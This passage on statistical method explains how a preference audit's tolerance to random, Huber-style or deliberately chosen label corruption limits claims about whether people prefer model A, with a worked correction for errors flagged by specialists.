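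With a larger lead, the same audit would support a stronger claim, provided the specialists' verdicts are right.

| Labels for A | Tolerance, Huber contamination | Tolerance, chosen flips | Claim that a 10% limit supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4% | 2% | None about which model people prefer |
| 57% | 14% | 7% | People prefer A, unless someone chose which labels to flip |
| 62% | 24% | 12% | People prefer A, even if someone chose which labels to flip |

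These tolerances come from a calculation that covers every possible corruption pattern of the stated kind. Retraining covers only the patterns tested, so anyone reporting a tolerance measured that way has to name them, as in "accuracy stayed above 70% when we flipped up to 12% of the labels at random or within a single topic". That result wouldn't show that the model tolerates 12% corruption in general.

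The audit can sometimes support a claim about A even when A's share is 52%, because the specialists know which option each error favoured. Suppose 38 of the 80 errors favoured A and 42 favoured B. Correcting for them raises A's estimated share to 52.4%, give or take about 1.8 points, so A is still ahead. The team could then write that, after correction for the errors specialists can detect, people prefer A. If 60 of the errors had favoured A and 20 had favoured B, the corrected share would be 48%, and the evidence would favour B.
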